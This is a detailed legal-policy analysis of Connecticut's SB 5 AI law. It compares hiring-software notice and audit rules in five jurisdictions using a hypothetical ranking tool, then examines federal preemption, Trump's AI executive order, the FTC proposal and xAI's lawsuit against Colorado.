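SB 5 requires no audit, so it won't produce the meaningless certificates that some vendors in New York have advertised. It relies on employers to test their tools voluntarily, in case they have to defend a discrimination claim. A recent ruling could make it harder for applicants to obtain the results of those tests. Moore & Van Allen reports that in May 2026, in *Mobley v. Workday*, a federal magistrate judge in California held that attorney-client privilege protected Workday's bias-testing data because its lawyers had selected the data and used the results to give legal advice.

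The ruling doesn't cover every bias test or bind Connecticut's courts. But if those courts follow it, an employer could test ShelfRank through its lawyers, find that it marks down older applicants, and keep the result from an applicant who sues. If the result was good, the employer could give up the privilege and present the result as evidence. The firm already advises employers that test their tools to consider involving lawyers from the start.

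## One employer under five sets of rules

An employer can comply with all five sets of hiring rules at once, because none seems to forbid something that another requires. The rules differ a good deal in which tools they cover and what a rejected applicant can get.

Suppose the clothing retailer from the earlier examples is a chain with shops in New Haven, Denver, Los Angeles, Chicago and Brooklyn. In November 2027 each shop advertises for an assistant manager and gets 200 applications. ShelfRank, which learned its scoring from past hires, ranks them. A recruiter reads the top 20, and the chain rejects everyone else. At each shop, a local applicant ranks 140th, and these five applicants all have the same work history. Each place's rules apply to the rejection there, because no person considered the application.

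Colorado's duties depend partly on rules that its Attorney General, Phil Weiser, adopted on November 19, 2026. Staney (2026) notes in a newsletter for recruiters, *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof*, that the rules weren't yet final in early December and that a court order has paused enforcement during xAI's lawsuit. The example assumes that by late 2027 the rules are final and the lawsuit has been resolved in Colorado's favour.

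### The application, step by step

| Step | Connecticut | Colorado | California | Illinois | New York City | One practice for all five? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing before use | Not required, but tests can be evidence | Not required | Written risk assessment; a lack of testing can count against the employer | Not required, but the employer is liable for discriminatory effects | Independent bias audit every year, with a public summary | Yes, New York's audit plus California's assessment |
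| Notice | In writing to each applicant before the decision, with six items | A link or posting before use | Before or when the employer collects the data, with the applicant's rights | Required, but no official guidance on content | 10 business days before use; a website notice is enough | Yes, one long notice |
| Decision | No discrimination | No discrimination | No discrimination; an opt-out or a human appeal, with exceptions | No discriminatory effect; no ZIP codes as a proxy | Nothing beyond the audit | Yes |
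| After a rejection | Nothing | Explanation within 30 days; correction; human review if commercially reasonable | On request, the tool's output and how the employer used it | No explanation | On written request, types and sources of data, if not already online | Possible, but most employers will prefer local versions |
| Records | None | Three years | Four years | No period in the AI provisions | Audit summary stays online until six months after last use | Yes, keep everything for four years |
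| Who enforces | Attorney General; the applicant can bring a discrimination complaint | Attorney General | Privacy agency and Attorney General; the applicant can bring a discrimination claim | State human rights department and the applicant | City consumer and worker protection department | |

Only New York City requires the chain to test ShelfRank for bias. But once the chain has paid for a New York audit, it can use the results everywhere. It can present them in Connecticut and California as evidence that it tested the tool, and use them in Illinois to spot possible discrimination. The chain would be wise to test for age bias too, because all the discrimination laws cover age and New York's audit rules don't.

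The notice takes more drafting. California's is the longest, according to Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, a comparison of the California and Colorado rules. It has to explain, among other things, what kind of output the tool produces, whether that output is the only factor, what the human's role is, and what happens to people who opt out. It also has to tell applicants that the business may not retaliate against them for using their rights. A single notice for all five shops could start with SB 5's six items and add:

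- California's explanation of the process and of the applicant's rights
- the qualifications and characteristics that ShelfRank assesses, and how to request an alternative process, for New York
- how to get more information after a rejection, for Colorado

If the chain keeps this notice permanently on its careers page and puts it on every application form, it should meet all the deadlines. The web page covers New York's notice period of 10 business days, and the form covers SB 5's requirement of written notice to each applicant. Illinois is less certain because the state withdrew its proposed rules on the content of notices, but a notice this full would probably satisfy any reasonable version of them.

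One sentence in the notice, about the right to opt out or appeal, does need a local version. If the chain intends to give that right only to Californians, it has to either say so or extend the right to all applicants.

None of the five places forbids ranking or requires a human to make the initial decision. Because of Illinois's rule on ZIP codes, it is simplest for ShelfRank to ignore them in every city.

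The differences are largest after the rejection, when the Denver applicant has the most protection. After the initial explanation, Staney reports, the chain has 15 days to answer a request for more information, 10 days to confirm a request for human review, and 45 days to complete the review, in which the reviewer can't use AI. Byte Back (2026), a law firm's blog, reports that an August draft of the rules also required the chain to give the principal reasons for the rejection, and that a vague reference to "internal standards or policies" would not have been enough. The draft would have restored a right that Colorado had seemed to give up when the legislature left principal reasons out of the 2026 act.

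The October draft went further. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, a letter for the US Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw (2026) objects that the draft treated a person's final rank and score as personal data that the employer must hand over on request. The draft also required employers to name their data sources, including individual data brokers, schools and former employers. The Chamber wanted employers to disclose only the categories of their sources, and warned that people could use disclosed scores to work out how a vendor's model operates.

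In Los Angeles, too, the applicant can ask for ShelfRank's output about her, so she could learn that she came 140th, but the New Haven applicant can't. The Chicago applicant has no right to an explanation either, but she can file a charge and sue if she thinks the ranking had a discriminatory effect. If she has evidence, being able to sue is more useful to her than a letter describing the software.

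The chain could legally send Denver's letter to all 900 people it rejects in the five cities, instead of just the 180 in Denver. But each letter is a written statement of how much the software mattered to the rejection, and an employer has little reason to volunteer one. I expect most large employers to use the same notice everywhere before a decision and follow local procedures after it.

### Where the rules come closest to a clash

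Business groups told Weiser in October that his rules might conflict with existing laws, according to Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window*. But Crenshaw's objections to the presumption, the deadlines and the naming of sources are about burden, and an employer could meet all of those duties without breaking another state's hiring law. Three combinations of rules come closer to a real conflict.

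The first concerns race data. A New York auditor needs to know applicants' race, but many applicants don't give it. An employer could estimate it from where they live, but Illinois bans using ZIP codes as a proxy for race, and it is unclear whether the ban applies when the only purpose is to look for bias. The chain can avoid the problem by asking applicants to state their race voluntarily and accepting that some won't.

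An employer that tests through its lawyers may be able to keep a bad result out of court if other courts follow the *Workday* ruling. It can't do that with a New York audit, because it has to publish the summary. If the summary shows an impact ratio of 0.67 for women, a rejected applicant in Chicago can attach it to her complaint. The chain can obey both New York's and Illinois's laws, but publishing the audit makes it easier for applicants to sue under Illinois law.

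The third is the contract with ShelfRank's developer. A clause making the chain pay for the developer's own discrimination is generally void in Colorado but may be valid in Connecticut. A national contract can handle this with a one-paragraph exception for Colorado.

### One recruiter, six tests

Coverage has no single answer. In a version of the example with one fact changed, the recruiter reads all 200 applications with ShelfRank's ranking on her screen and invites 20 people. In nearly every round, 19 of those 20 are in ShelfRank's top 20.

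| Rules | What brings a tool within them | This recruiter |
|---|---|---|
| Connecticut, SB 5 | The output meaningfully alters the outcome | Unclear |
| Colorado, 2026 act | The output is more than a trivial factor and affects the outcome | Presumed covered, unless the employer shows a real review |
| California, privacy rules | The tool replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making | Not covered, if her review is genuine |
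| California, discrimination rules | The tool makes a decision or helps a person make it | Covered |
| Illinois | The employer uses AI in hiring | Covered |
| New York City | The output stands alone, outweighs every other criterion or overrules other conclusions | Arguable, and the employer will probably say no |

The answer in Connecticut depends on whom the recruiter would have invited without the ranking. She and the tool agreed on 19 of 20 people, but a good recruiter and a good tool might pick the same people independently. The chain could test this by hiding the ranking from her for a few rounds. If only 12 of the 20 people she then picked were in ShelfRank's top 20, the ranking would seem to be changing about seven of her choices. SB 5 doesn't require anyone to run this check, and the Attorney General would have to prove the ranking's effect without it.

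Colorado puts the burden on the employer. In its *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026), the Colorado Department of Law offered two standards for excluding outputs from the act. The first would have excluded only outputs with a trifling effect. The department chose the second, which also lets an employer argue that other information played a significantly larger role. Byte Back thought this standard would make it easier to stay outside the act.

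But under the adopted rules, Staney reports, an employer that sees a candidate's rank or score before or during the decision is presumed to have been influenced by it. To rebut this, the chain needs evidence that the recruiter analysed substantial other information and had the expertise, authority and time to do so. Evidence that she sometimes went against the tool also helps. Reading every file therefore helps, but if she got through 200 applications in 100 minutes, she averaged 30 seconds on each, and the chain would have trouble showing that she analysed them.

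Crenshaw complained that the October draft confused correlation with causation, since it presumed that the output had influenced any decision consistent with it. That criticism is fair, because a decision can match the output without being influenced by it. The adopted rule, as Staney quotes it, seems to rely instead on whether the decision maker saw the output, which avoids the confusion but covers more employers. The argument for a presumption is that only the employer knows how its recruiter worked.

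Under California's privacy rules, it doesn't matter how often she follows the ranking, as long as she genuinely reviews each application and can change the result. CCIA (2026) urged Colorado to tighten its threshold, calling it "significantly lower" than California's.

The chain can safely treat ShelfRank as covered everywhere, because giving a notice that no law required breaks none of these rules. Coverage costs the most in New York, where it means buying an audit, so employers there have the strongest reason to argue that their tools aren't covered.

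### What the differences cost

SB 5's fiscal note and Colorado's appropriation cover only the states' own staff, not what employers spend because the laws differ. The chamber of commerce's estimate for SB 435 covers only the bill's audits, and the chamber opposed the bill. California's privacy agency published an impact estimate for its own regulations, but that can't show how much the other four sets of rules add.

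Crenshaw complains that Colorado never published a quantitative analysis of what its rules would cost businesses. The Chamber represents businesses that want looser rules and more time, but it is right that such an analysis would help. According to the Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking*, Colorado law let anyone request a cost-benefit analysis within five days of the proposed rules' publication. That deadline had passed long before the Chamber's October letter.

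Law firms mostly describe the work without estimating its cost. Seyfarth's *Colorado Releases Proposed Rules for Its AI and Chatbot Safety Laws* (2026) warns that the draft rules create more operational work than the statutes suggest. The firm advises employers on such work, so it has some interest in making this warning, but the list of deadlines in the adopted rules supports it.

Without good figures, we can still separate two kinds of cost. The first is keeping up with each place's rules, which costs about the same however many people apply. Suppose, for illustration, that each extra state takes 20 hours of a lawyer's time a year at $400 an hour, or $8,000. A chain with 40,000 applicants there would pay 20 cents per applicant, and a firm with 400 would pay $20. This supports NetChoice's point that a patchwork is hardest on small companies, at least those that hire in several states. California's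 privacy rules exempt many small companies because they cover only businesses with annual revenue above about $28 million or large dealings in personal data. Colorado's act and SB 5 have no such threshold.

The other cost rises with the number of applicants and depends on how strict a law is, not on whether it differs from other states' laws. In the example, Colorado's rules require 180 explanations, plus a human review for some of the people who ask. A national law copied from Colorado's would require 900 explanations, so the chain would spend less on lawyers but more on letters and reviewers. Uniformity is certain to save the chain money only if the uniform rule is also fairly weak, and employers who ask for one national standard don't always distinguish between a uniform rule and a weak one.

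SB 5 adds little to either cost for a chain that already complies elsewhere. The chain needs ShelfRank's name and the types and sources of its data for Colorado anyway, but Connecticut requires the chain to provide this information earlier and to everyone.

### Whether vendors build to the strictest rule

It is too early to tell whether vendors are building their products to the strictest rule, since Colorado adopted its rules only in November 2026. They have some reason to, because a developer that sells to Colorado employers must document its tool's intended uses, training data and known limitations, and explain how to monitor it and review its output. It can then send the same file to Connecticut customers with little extra work. Consumer Finance Monitor's *Colorado Publishes Draft ADMT Regulations* (2026) gives a law firm's forecast that Colorado's rules will influence AI policy more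 generally, because they cover kinds of data that California's exempt.

Employers can confine a procedure to one state more easily than a document. Software can send an explanation to a rejected applicant in Denver and a two-line email to one in New Haven. An employer can also stop using a tool in just one place, as an employer in the Cornell study did in New York City. Connecticut applicants may therefore benefit from better-documented software without getting any of the rights that led to the documentation.

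Colorado's rules could still make SB 5 easier to enforce. If the chain uses the same process in both states and writes to applicants in Denver that the ranking decided whose applications it read, it would have trouble convincing Connecticut's Attorney General that the ranking had no effect. But to use the Denver letters as evidence, he would have to know to ask for them.

SB 5 rarely determines how a national employer hires. It matters more to employers that hire only in Connecticut, such as a hospital in Hartford or a family-owned chain of shops, because there may be no other law that requires them to tell applicants about their hiring software.

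## Executive orders, funding conditions and lawsuits against state AI laws

President Trump can't repeal or suspend SB 5 himself. Without Congress, his administration can ask a court to strike the act down, try to withhold federal money from Connecticut, or argue that existing federal law already overrides part of it. Colorado has been the main target so far. The Justice Department joined a lawsuit against Colorado's AI act in April 2026, and the state agreed to hold off on enforcing it, but no court has decided whether that act is constitutional.

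### When federal law overrides state law

The Constitution makes federal law supreme over state law, but the federal law has to come from Congress or from an agency using a power that Congress gave it. Preemption takes three forms:

- Express preemption, where Congress writes it into a statute. The federal law on employee benefit plans, for instance, supersedes most state laws that relate to such plans.
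- Field preemption, where Congress has regulated a subject so thoroughly that it left the states no room, as with the safety of nuclear plants.
- Conflict preemption, where a company can't obey both laws, or where the state law is a serious obstacle to what Congress wanted. In 2011 the Supreme Court held that patients couldn't sue makers of generic drugs under state law for weak warning labels, because federal law required the makers to copy the brand-name label.

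Congress has passed no general AI statute, so there is little basis for arguing that federal law expressly preempts SB 5's hiring rules or occupies their field. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the main federal law on job discrimination, leaves state laws in place unless they require or permit something it forbids, such as adjusting test scores by race or sex. Federal law would override a Connecticut rule that made the New Haven retailer add ten points to every woman's ShelfRank score, but SB 5 only makes the retailer tell applicants about the score.

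An executive order directs federal agencies. It doesn't change what a state may require of a private company, so an employer that ignored SB 5 couldn't use the order as a defence.

### The order of December 2025

Trump signed Executive Order 14365 on December 11, 2025. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), makes three complaints about state AI laws: they form a patchwork, they make companies build ideological bias into models, and they sometimes regulate business in other states. Colorado is the only state it names. The accusation of bias was overstated even for Colorado. Tech Policy Press' *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction* points out that the state's 2024 act required measures against algorithmic discrimination but didn't expressly require anyone to embed ideological bias.

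The order assigned six main tasks:

| Task | Who | Due | Could it displace a state law? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Challenge state AI laws in court | A new AI Litigation Task Force at the Justice Department | Set up by January 10, 2026 | Yes, if a court agrees |
| List "onerous" state AI laws | Commerce Department | March 11, 2026 | No, but the list guides lawsuits and funding |
| Put conditions on leftover broadband money | Commerce Department | March 11, 2026 | No, but the state may lose money |
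| Explain when the federal ban on deceptive business practices overrides state AI laws | Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | March 11, 2026 | No, though a court may find the reasoning persuasive |
| Consider a national disclosure standard for AI models | Federal Communications Commission (FCC) | Start within 90 days of the list | Only if Congress has given the FCC that power |
| Draft a bill | White House advisers | No date | Only if Congress passes it |

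The Commerce Department's list must include at least two kinds of law: those that make AI models alter truthful outputs and those that may compel disclosures in violation of the Constitution. The notices SB 5 requires could put it in the second group. But the order calls for a review of existing laws, and SB 5 was still a committee bill on March 11, when the list was due, so only a late or updated list could include it.

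The FCC task is less of a threat to SB 5 than to California's SB 53. A federal reporting standard for AI models would conflict mainly with SB 53's publication duties, which SB 5 doesn't include. The FCC also probably has no power over how companies report on AI models, since Congress created it to regulate communications.

The draft bill cannot propose overriding state laws on child safety, on data centres (apart from general permitting reforms) or on a state's own purchase and use of AI. That would protect much of SB 5, including its chatbot rules for minors, limits on children's feeds and rules for state agencies. The exemptions don't cover its hiring notices, subscription rule, metadata rule or whistleblower section. They limit only what the White House proposes to Congress, so they don't stop the task force from suing over a child safety law.

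### The money at stake

The broadband money comes from BEAD, a federal programme Congress created in 2021 to bring high-speed internet to places without it. The administration changed the programme's rules in 2025 to make construction cheaper, which left some states with money they didn't need for building. The order would deny this leftover money to states with AI laws on the Commerce Department's list.

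Connecticut's original share of BEAD was about $144 million, small by national standards, and only the leftover part would be at risk. If a quarter were left over, Connecticut could lose $36 million, about 40 times what its legislature expects to spend each year on staff to enforce SB 5. But the order applies the condition only as far as federal law allows, and Congress created BEAD to build networks and did not tie the money to states' AI laws. States that lost money would have a good case that the Commerce Department had added a condition Congress never set.

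A less noticed part of the order, which may matter more to Connecticut, tells agencies to consider putting similar conditions on their other discretionary grants. A state that already has an offending law could keep its grant by signing a binding agreement not to enforce the law while the grant lasts. Such an agreement would have limited effect in Illinois, where workers can file charges and sue under the AI hiring law themselves. Connecticut's legislature kept private lawsuits out of SB 5 to reassure business, and only the Attorney General can enforce the hiring notices and most of the chatbot rules. If he agreed to stop, those parts of the act would remain law, but nobody could enforce them while the grant lasted.

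### What the Justice Department and the FTC have done

The Justice Department's move to join xAI's suit against Colorado, on April 24, 2026, was its first intervention in a case over state AI regulation, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026). In August it supported xAI again, this time against Minnesota's ban on nudification technology, which turns ordinary photos of people into fake nudes. It filed a statement of interest, which lets the government argue a point without joining the case, according to Raw Story's *Trump DOJ sides with Elon Musk in fight against nudify ban* (2026). So the department's interest isn't confined to discrimination laws. (The task force on AI misuse that Dille (2026), in *Justice Department creates new task force to police AI misuse*, reported in November has a different purpose, coordinating the department's own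 criminal and civil enforcement.)

The FTC missed its March deadline but voted 2–0 in July to seek comments on a proposed policy statement. Its announcement uses Colorado as its example and doesn't mention Connecticut.

Under the proposal's theory, users expect an AI system to pursue the goals they give it, so a company that secretly steers it towards some other goal deceives them. A state law that requires such steering would therefore conflict with the federal ban on deception. The agency concedes that the FTC Act doesn't expressly preempt state law, as Arnold & Porter's *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026) explains, so preemption depends on showing a conflict.

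Suppose ShelfRank's developer changes the scoring so that men and women get similar average scores, because it is worried about discrimination claims. It still tells retailers that ShelfRank ranks people only by how well they are likely to do the job. Under the FTC's theory, the developer has deceived the retailers, even if it made the change to comply with state law.

The developer could, however, tell the retailers what it changed. Arnold & Porter therefore thinks that state rules on transparency, risk management or discrimination can arguably coexist with the FTC Act. The FTC could instead argue, under the obstacle version of conflict preemption, that these laws pressure developers to make changes that are difficult to disclose fully. That argument might work against a law that creates liability for discriminatory results, but it makes little sense against SB 5's hiring notices, which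 require vendors and employers to disclose more about their software.

SB 5's chatbot rules require changes to what an AI system produces. An operator has to stop its chatbot from flirting with a 14-year-old, even if she asks it to flirt. But the operator can disclose this restriction, and the FTC's proposal is aimed at steering that companies hide.

A policy statement explains how an agency intends to use its powers, and courts don't have to accept its view of preemption. The FTC's proposed statement also raises a First Amendment problem. Noble and Tsukayama (2026) object in *EFF Joins Call for FTC to Drop Its Disastrous AI Policy Proposal* that the government would make itself the arbiter of truth. xAI's main complaint against Colorado was that a government shouldn't dictate a model's answers, and a company could make much the same complaint about the FTC. The ACLU (2026) adds that the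 state laws in question cover fields where the law has long protected people from the same discrimination by human decision makers.

### xAI's suit against Colorado

xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, sued Colorado's Attorney General, Phil Weiser, on April 9, 2026, twelve weeks before the state's 2024 act was due to take effect. Its complaint makes six claims under four parts of the Constitution, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser*:

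- Free speech. The act would have made xAI change Grok's training, instructions and outputs to fit Colorado's views, as Baker Botts' *xAI Sues to Enjoin Colorado’s AI Act Before June 30 Effective Date* summarises the claim.
- Interstate commerce, which the Constitution lets Congress regulate and which states may not unduly burden.
- Due process, because the act was too vague for a company to know what it required.
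- Equal protection. The act prohibited algorithmic discrimination but exempted discrimination meant to "increase diversity or redress historical discrimination", so in xAI's view it approved of one kind of discrimination while banning another.

None of these is a preemption claim, so xAI's lawsuit, the best-known federal challenge to a state AI law so far, doesn't depend on any federal AI policy.

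The Justice Department relied on equal protection, which also gave it a legal basis for joining the case. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 lets the United States join any equal protection suit that the US Attorney General certifies as of general public importance. On the day it arrived, the judge approved the department's request to join, which Colorado didn't oppose.

In its press release, the Justice Department (2026) objected to the diversity exemption and the duty to prevent unintentional disparate impact. It develops the second objection in its complaint, arguing that a deployer required to monitor results and correct disparities will adjust its software until results are equal across groups, and will therefore be treating people according to race or sex.

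Some employers might well respond that way. But an employer that found ShelfRank ranking women too low could instead remove the cause, such as a penalty for career gaps, for men and women alike. It would then consider sex when testing the tool, but not when scoring anyone. Employers have also had to worry about disparate impact under federal law for decades. If a duty to avoid it violates equal protection, as the department argues, much of federal employment law is vulnerable along with Colorado's law.

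### The order of April 27

No judge ruled on these arguments. On the day the Justice Department joined, the three parties asked the court to suspend the case, and a magistrate judge agreed on April 27. News reports that a judge blocked the act, such as NTD's *Judge Blocks Enforcement of Colorado’s New AI Law*, are accurate but easy to misread, because Colorado had also asked for the order. In the NTD report, Brett Shumate, the head of the Justice Department's Civil Division, claims that Colorado "immediately caved".

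Weiser gave up little at the time. According to the joint motion, which Proskauer quotes, he didn't intend to write rules until the legislative session ended, or to enforce the act until the rules were finished. The legislature was expected to replace the act anyway. The order may be a bigger disadvantage to Colorado in 2027 because of how the parties worded it.

The U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado's *Minute Order* (2026) covers the 2024 act and any replacement passed in the same session, which includes SB 26-189. It applies beyond xAI, though Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* describes the agreement as limited to xAI. The order does more than postpone enforcement, because it bars Weiser from even opening an investigation into violations that occur up to 14 days after the court rules on xAI's request for a preliminary injunction, which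 would block the law while the case continues.

Colorado's act will apply from January 1, 2027, but for a while nobody will be able to enforce its new duties. If the court rules on April 1, for example, the Attorney General couldn't take action against a Denver retailer for sending no explanations to rejected applicants from January to mid-April, even if Colorado wins. According to Crenshaw, Weiser's office has said that even afterwards it will concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adjust. Crenshaw complains that this promise isn't binding.

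The case remained open after the repeal, but as of mid-November its docket showed no request for an injunction, no ruling on any of xAI's claims, and no new filing since April except a lawyer's withdrawal. xAI has 28 days from the final adoption of Colorado's rules to request an injunction and, if necessary, amend its complaint. Weiser adopted the rules on November 19. The deadline is December 17 if that counts as final adoption, and later if the rules become final only after the remaining formalities.

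xAI will need to rewrite much of its case, because the 2026 act has no duty of reasonable care. What remains to attack is mostly the disclosures and the provision that divides fault between developers and deployers. The FTC has already complained that the new act could make developers liable for discrimination caused by their customers. That is partly wrong, since a developer is liable only when the customer uses the tool as the developer intended, marketed or agreed to.

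### How far the lawsuit caused the repeal

The order of events suggests that Colorado would have replaced its act without the suit:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| May 2024 | Governor Polis signs the act and asks for changes |
| August 2025 | The legislature delays it to June 30, 2026 |
| December 11, 2025 | Trump's order criticises it |
| March 17, 2026 | Polis's work group publishes a much narrower replacement |
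| April 9 | xAI sues |
| April 24–27 | The Justice Department joins, and the court halts enforcement |
| May 1–14 | The legislature introduces and passes the replacement, and Polis signs it |

Arnold & Porter's *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law but the FTC Says That’s Not Enough* (2026) reports that the work group's proposal, which became the basis for SB 26-189, came three weeks before the lawsuit, and that the court halted enforcement because the law was likely to be replaced. The coming repeal therefore did more to stop the lawsuit than the lawsuit did to cause the repeal.

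The suit doesn't seem to have made the replacement much weaker. The March proposal would have given companies 90 days to cure a violation, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *The Colorado AI Act Hits a Wall* (2026), and the enacted version gives them 60. The suit may have helped the bill pass in two weeks, since legislators who preferred the old act could no longer expect it to be enforced that summer.

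Trump's order is harder to rule out as a cause of the repeal, because it came before the work group's proposal. Squire Patton Boggs attributes the replacement effort "in part" to pressure from his administration. But by then the governor had wanted changes for nineteen months, industry had lobbied for them, and the legislature had tried once to make them and failed. Local politics probably explains most of the repeal, with federal pressure strengthening the side that was already winning. Connecticut, by comparison, passed a new AI law under the same federal order, even though its governor had opposed SB 2.

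### Could a court strike down SB 5's notices?

The First Amendment limits a state's power to compel speech as well as to restrict it, though courts give states more leeway to require factual disclosures from businesses.

Connecticut is in the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that also covers New York and Vermont. In 2009 the court upheld New York City's rule that chain restaurants post calorie counts. But in 1996 it had blocked a Vermont law requiring labels on milk from cows treated with a growth hormone, because the state's main reason was that consumers were curious. So even a factual notice needs a reasonable purpose.

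SB 5's hiring notices are mostly factual, so they look more like the calorie counts. Connecticut also has a better reason than curiosity for requiring them, since applicants who don't know that software ranked them can hardly find out whether it discriminated. The exception for trade secrets removes another objection that vendors might raise. A court would probably be most likely to question the requirement to explain how the tool will assess an applicant's data, because writing that explanation takes more judgement than giving a product name.

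xAI has already tested a similar argument in California. It sued over a state law that requires AI developers to disclose information about their training data, and in March 2026 a federal court refused to block the law, according to PPC Land's *xAI sues Colorado to block AI bias law claiming First Amendment violations*. That was a preliminary ruling, and it doesn't bind courts in Connecticut, but the California law asks developers for more sensitive information than SB 5's notice does.

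The reminders that a chatbot is an AI should be safe for the same reason. They are true, and an operator can comply with one line of text on the screen.

SB 5's social media warning is much more vulnerable to legal challenge, as the ruling against Colorado's warning suggests. NetChoice sued New York over a similar warning on November 13, 2026, arguing that the state was forcing websites to display the state's message (Foster, 2026, *NetChoice Sues New York*). New York's labels concern addictive features (Mion, 2026, *New York hit with lawsuit over state's new social media warning label*). Connecticut's mental health warning is open to the same objection, and a court that was unsure about the message could still find the warning's size and duration excessive.

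An appeal in the New York case would go to the Second Circuit, whose decision would bind federal courts in Connecticut. SB 5's warning requirement doesn't take effect until January 2028, so Connecticut may know by then whether it can defend the requirement.

### Restrictions on what chatbots and feeds show children

The rules on how chatbots behave with children restrict speech rather than compel it, if a chatbot's output counts as speech. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida declined to rule at an early stage of a lawsuit that it does. The plaintiff was a mother whose son had died by suicide after conversations with a Character.AI chatbot.

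If other courts decide that chatbot output is protected speech, some of SB 5's bans will be easier to defend than others. The ban on sexually explicit conversations is probably the safest. The Supreme Court has long let states keep sexual material from minors, and in June 2025 it upheld a Texas law that makes pornographic websites check visitors' ages. The ban on romance without sex is harder to defend, because in 2011 the Court struck down California's ban on selling violent video games to children and refused to recognise new kinds of speech that states could keep from them. An operator could say that a chatbot playing a teenager's boyfriend is a kind of interactive novel. Connecticut would answer that a novel doesn't adapt to the reader or ask her to stay. The ban on manipulative techniques is easier to defend than the ban on romance, particularly where the chatbot tells a child she has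 to buy something to keep the relationship, because states can regulate deceptive selling.

Platforms will also object to the limits on personalised feeds. The most useful ruling for Connecticut is from September 2025, when the federal appeals court for California mostly refused to block that state's restrictions on feeds for minors. NetChoice had challenged the whole law at once and couldn't show that it was unconstitutional for every kind of feed. An individual platform with good evidence about its own feed might do better.

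NetChoice has also sued over New York's comparable law, the SAFE for Kids Act (Dickerson, 2026, *NetChoice sues N.Y, Vermont over kids' online laws*). That case could also reach the Second Circuit. Connecticut's presumption that users of unknown age are adults may help its defence, because fewer adults would lose access to a personalised feed by refusing to identify themselves.

### Other constitutional claims

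A state violates the Commerce Clause if it favours local companies over those from other states, or if its law burdens interstate trade far more than it benefits the public. SB 5 applies equally to vendors from Connecticut and other states. In his order, Trump also objects to laws that reach beyond a state's borders, but in 2023 the Supreme Court rejected a general rule against laws with large effects in other states. It let California ban the sale of pork from pigs kept in tight confinement, although nearly all of that pork came from other states.

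The hiring notices concern Connecticut jobs, so they are difficult to challenge on this ground. The metadata rule is slightly easier to challenge, because a company can't easily mark only the images that will reach Connecticut and may have to mark them all. But the largest generators have to do this for California anyway, so the burden is hard to attribute to Connecticut.

Employers may have a more realistic argument that SB 5 is too vague, because it is unclear exactly when a score "meaningfully alters the outcome". But courts tolerate more vagueness in civil laws than in criminal ones, and SB 5's fines for missing notices apply only to wilful violations. A judge would more likely interpret the phrase than strike it down.

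The equal protection argument that the Justice Department relied on in Colorado barely applies to SB 5, because the hiring sections don't require employers to monitor or correct disparities. The department could object that the provision on anti-bias testing encourages employers to adjust their results, but that provision only specifies what evidence a court may consider. The argument applies more naturally to Illinois's ban on AI with discriminatory effects.

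### Federal law on platforms

Section 230, enacted in 1996, protects online services from being treated as the publisher of what other people post. It expressly overrides inconsistent state laws, so companies have a real argument that it preempts parts of SB 5.

The argument is strongest against section 39's limits on feeds. In 2019 the Second Circuit held that Facebook kept its protection when its algorithms recommended other people's posts. A platform could argue that choosing which posts to show a 15-year-old is what a publisher does. Connecticut can answer that section 39 makes a platform liable for using a child's data without a parent's consent, not for the content of any post it recommends. The duty to block "sensitive content" is more vulnerable because it depends on what a post contains.

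Section 230 is much less help to a chatbot company because it covers information that somebody else provides, and a chatbot writes its own replies. Courts haven't settled the point, but an operator would have trouble arguing that a third party wrote its chatbot's message urging a child to stay up and talk.

The federal children's privacy law, COPPA, also overrides inconsistent state rules on collecting data from children under 13. A platform can generally comply with both COPPA and SB 5 by getting the parental consent each requires, so a conflict seems unlikely.

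None of these federal laws affects the hiring notices.

### Whether disclosure is safer in court than a duty to reduce harm

Disclosure rules compel speech, so SB 5 gives its opponents a First Amendment argument that a pure rule of conduct wouldn't. Trump's order already directs the Commerce Department to look for unconstitutional disclosure rules as well as laws that alter AI outputs. Connecticut may have exchanged one legal risk for another.

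But risk mandates can compel speech too. In 2024 the federal appeals court for California blocked a state requirement that online companies assess in writing whether their services could expose children to harmful material, and plan how to reduce the risk. The court thought the state was making companies give opinions on controversial content. An impact assessment of ShelfRank would be easier to defend, because whether it selects fewer women than men is a question about hiring that can be answered with figures.

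The more useful distinction is between laws that require facts and laws that require opinions. A law that makes an employer name its software is safer from legal challenge than one that makes a platform warn about mental health, although both require disclosure. By the same reasoning, a duty to count how many women a tool rejects should be safer than a duty to predict whether a website will upset children.

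For hiring, SB 5 is still probably safer from legal challenge than Colorado's 2024 act would have been, since it avoids the equal protection claim and most of the complaint about altering outputs. But Colorado replaced its duty of care before any court had ruled on it. The duty might have survived, so Connecticut's legislators may have given up a stronger law unnecessarily.

Vermont's design code for services that minors use is due to take effect at the start of 2027. It includes a duty of care based on how a service's design and use of data affect minors. NetChoice sued to stop it in November 2026. According to Sugue (2026), in *NetChoice sues Vermont over age code law*, the group argues, among other things, that the law doesn't clearly define the age checks it requires and would push websites to collect sensitive information from everyone. Between this suit and the New York cases, courts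 within the Second Circuit are considering a mandatory warning, limits on feeds and a duty of care at about the same time.

### When somebody might sue over SB 5

Nobody appears to have sued over SB 5 by early December 2026. Connecticut's Attorney General is defending another law, which lets people delete online profiles containing their personal data. Spokeo and other people-search companies argue that it punishes them for publishing material that is already public, according to Law360's *Spokeo Says Conn. Privacy Law Targets Protected Speech*.

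No one has sued over SB 5 yet, but companies still may. NetChoice sued Vermont about five weeks before that state's law was due to take effect, and a court may dismiss a challenge that comes too early. On the same timetable, NetChoice would sue Connecticut over the feeds and the warning in late 2027. Chatbot companies have more reason to sue now because their duties begin on January 1, 2027. Employers have until October 2027, but few would want to pay for a constitutional case over a requirement to send a paragraph of text.

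If a court strikes down the warning, the rest of the act should survive. Connecticut law presumes that the valid parts of an act remain in force when a court invalidates another part, and SB 5's hiring notices don't depend on its rules for social media.

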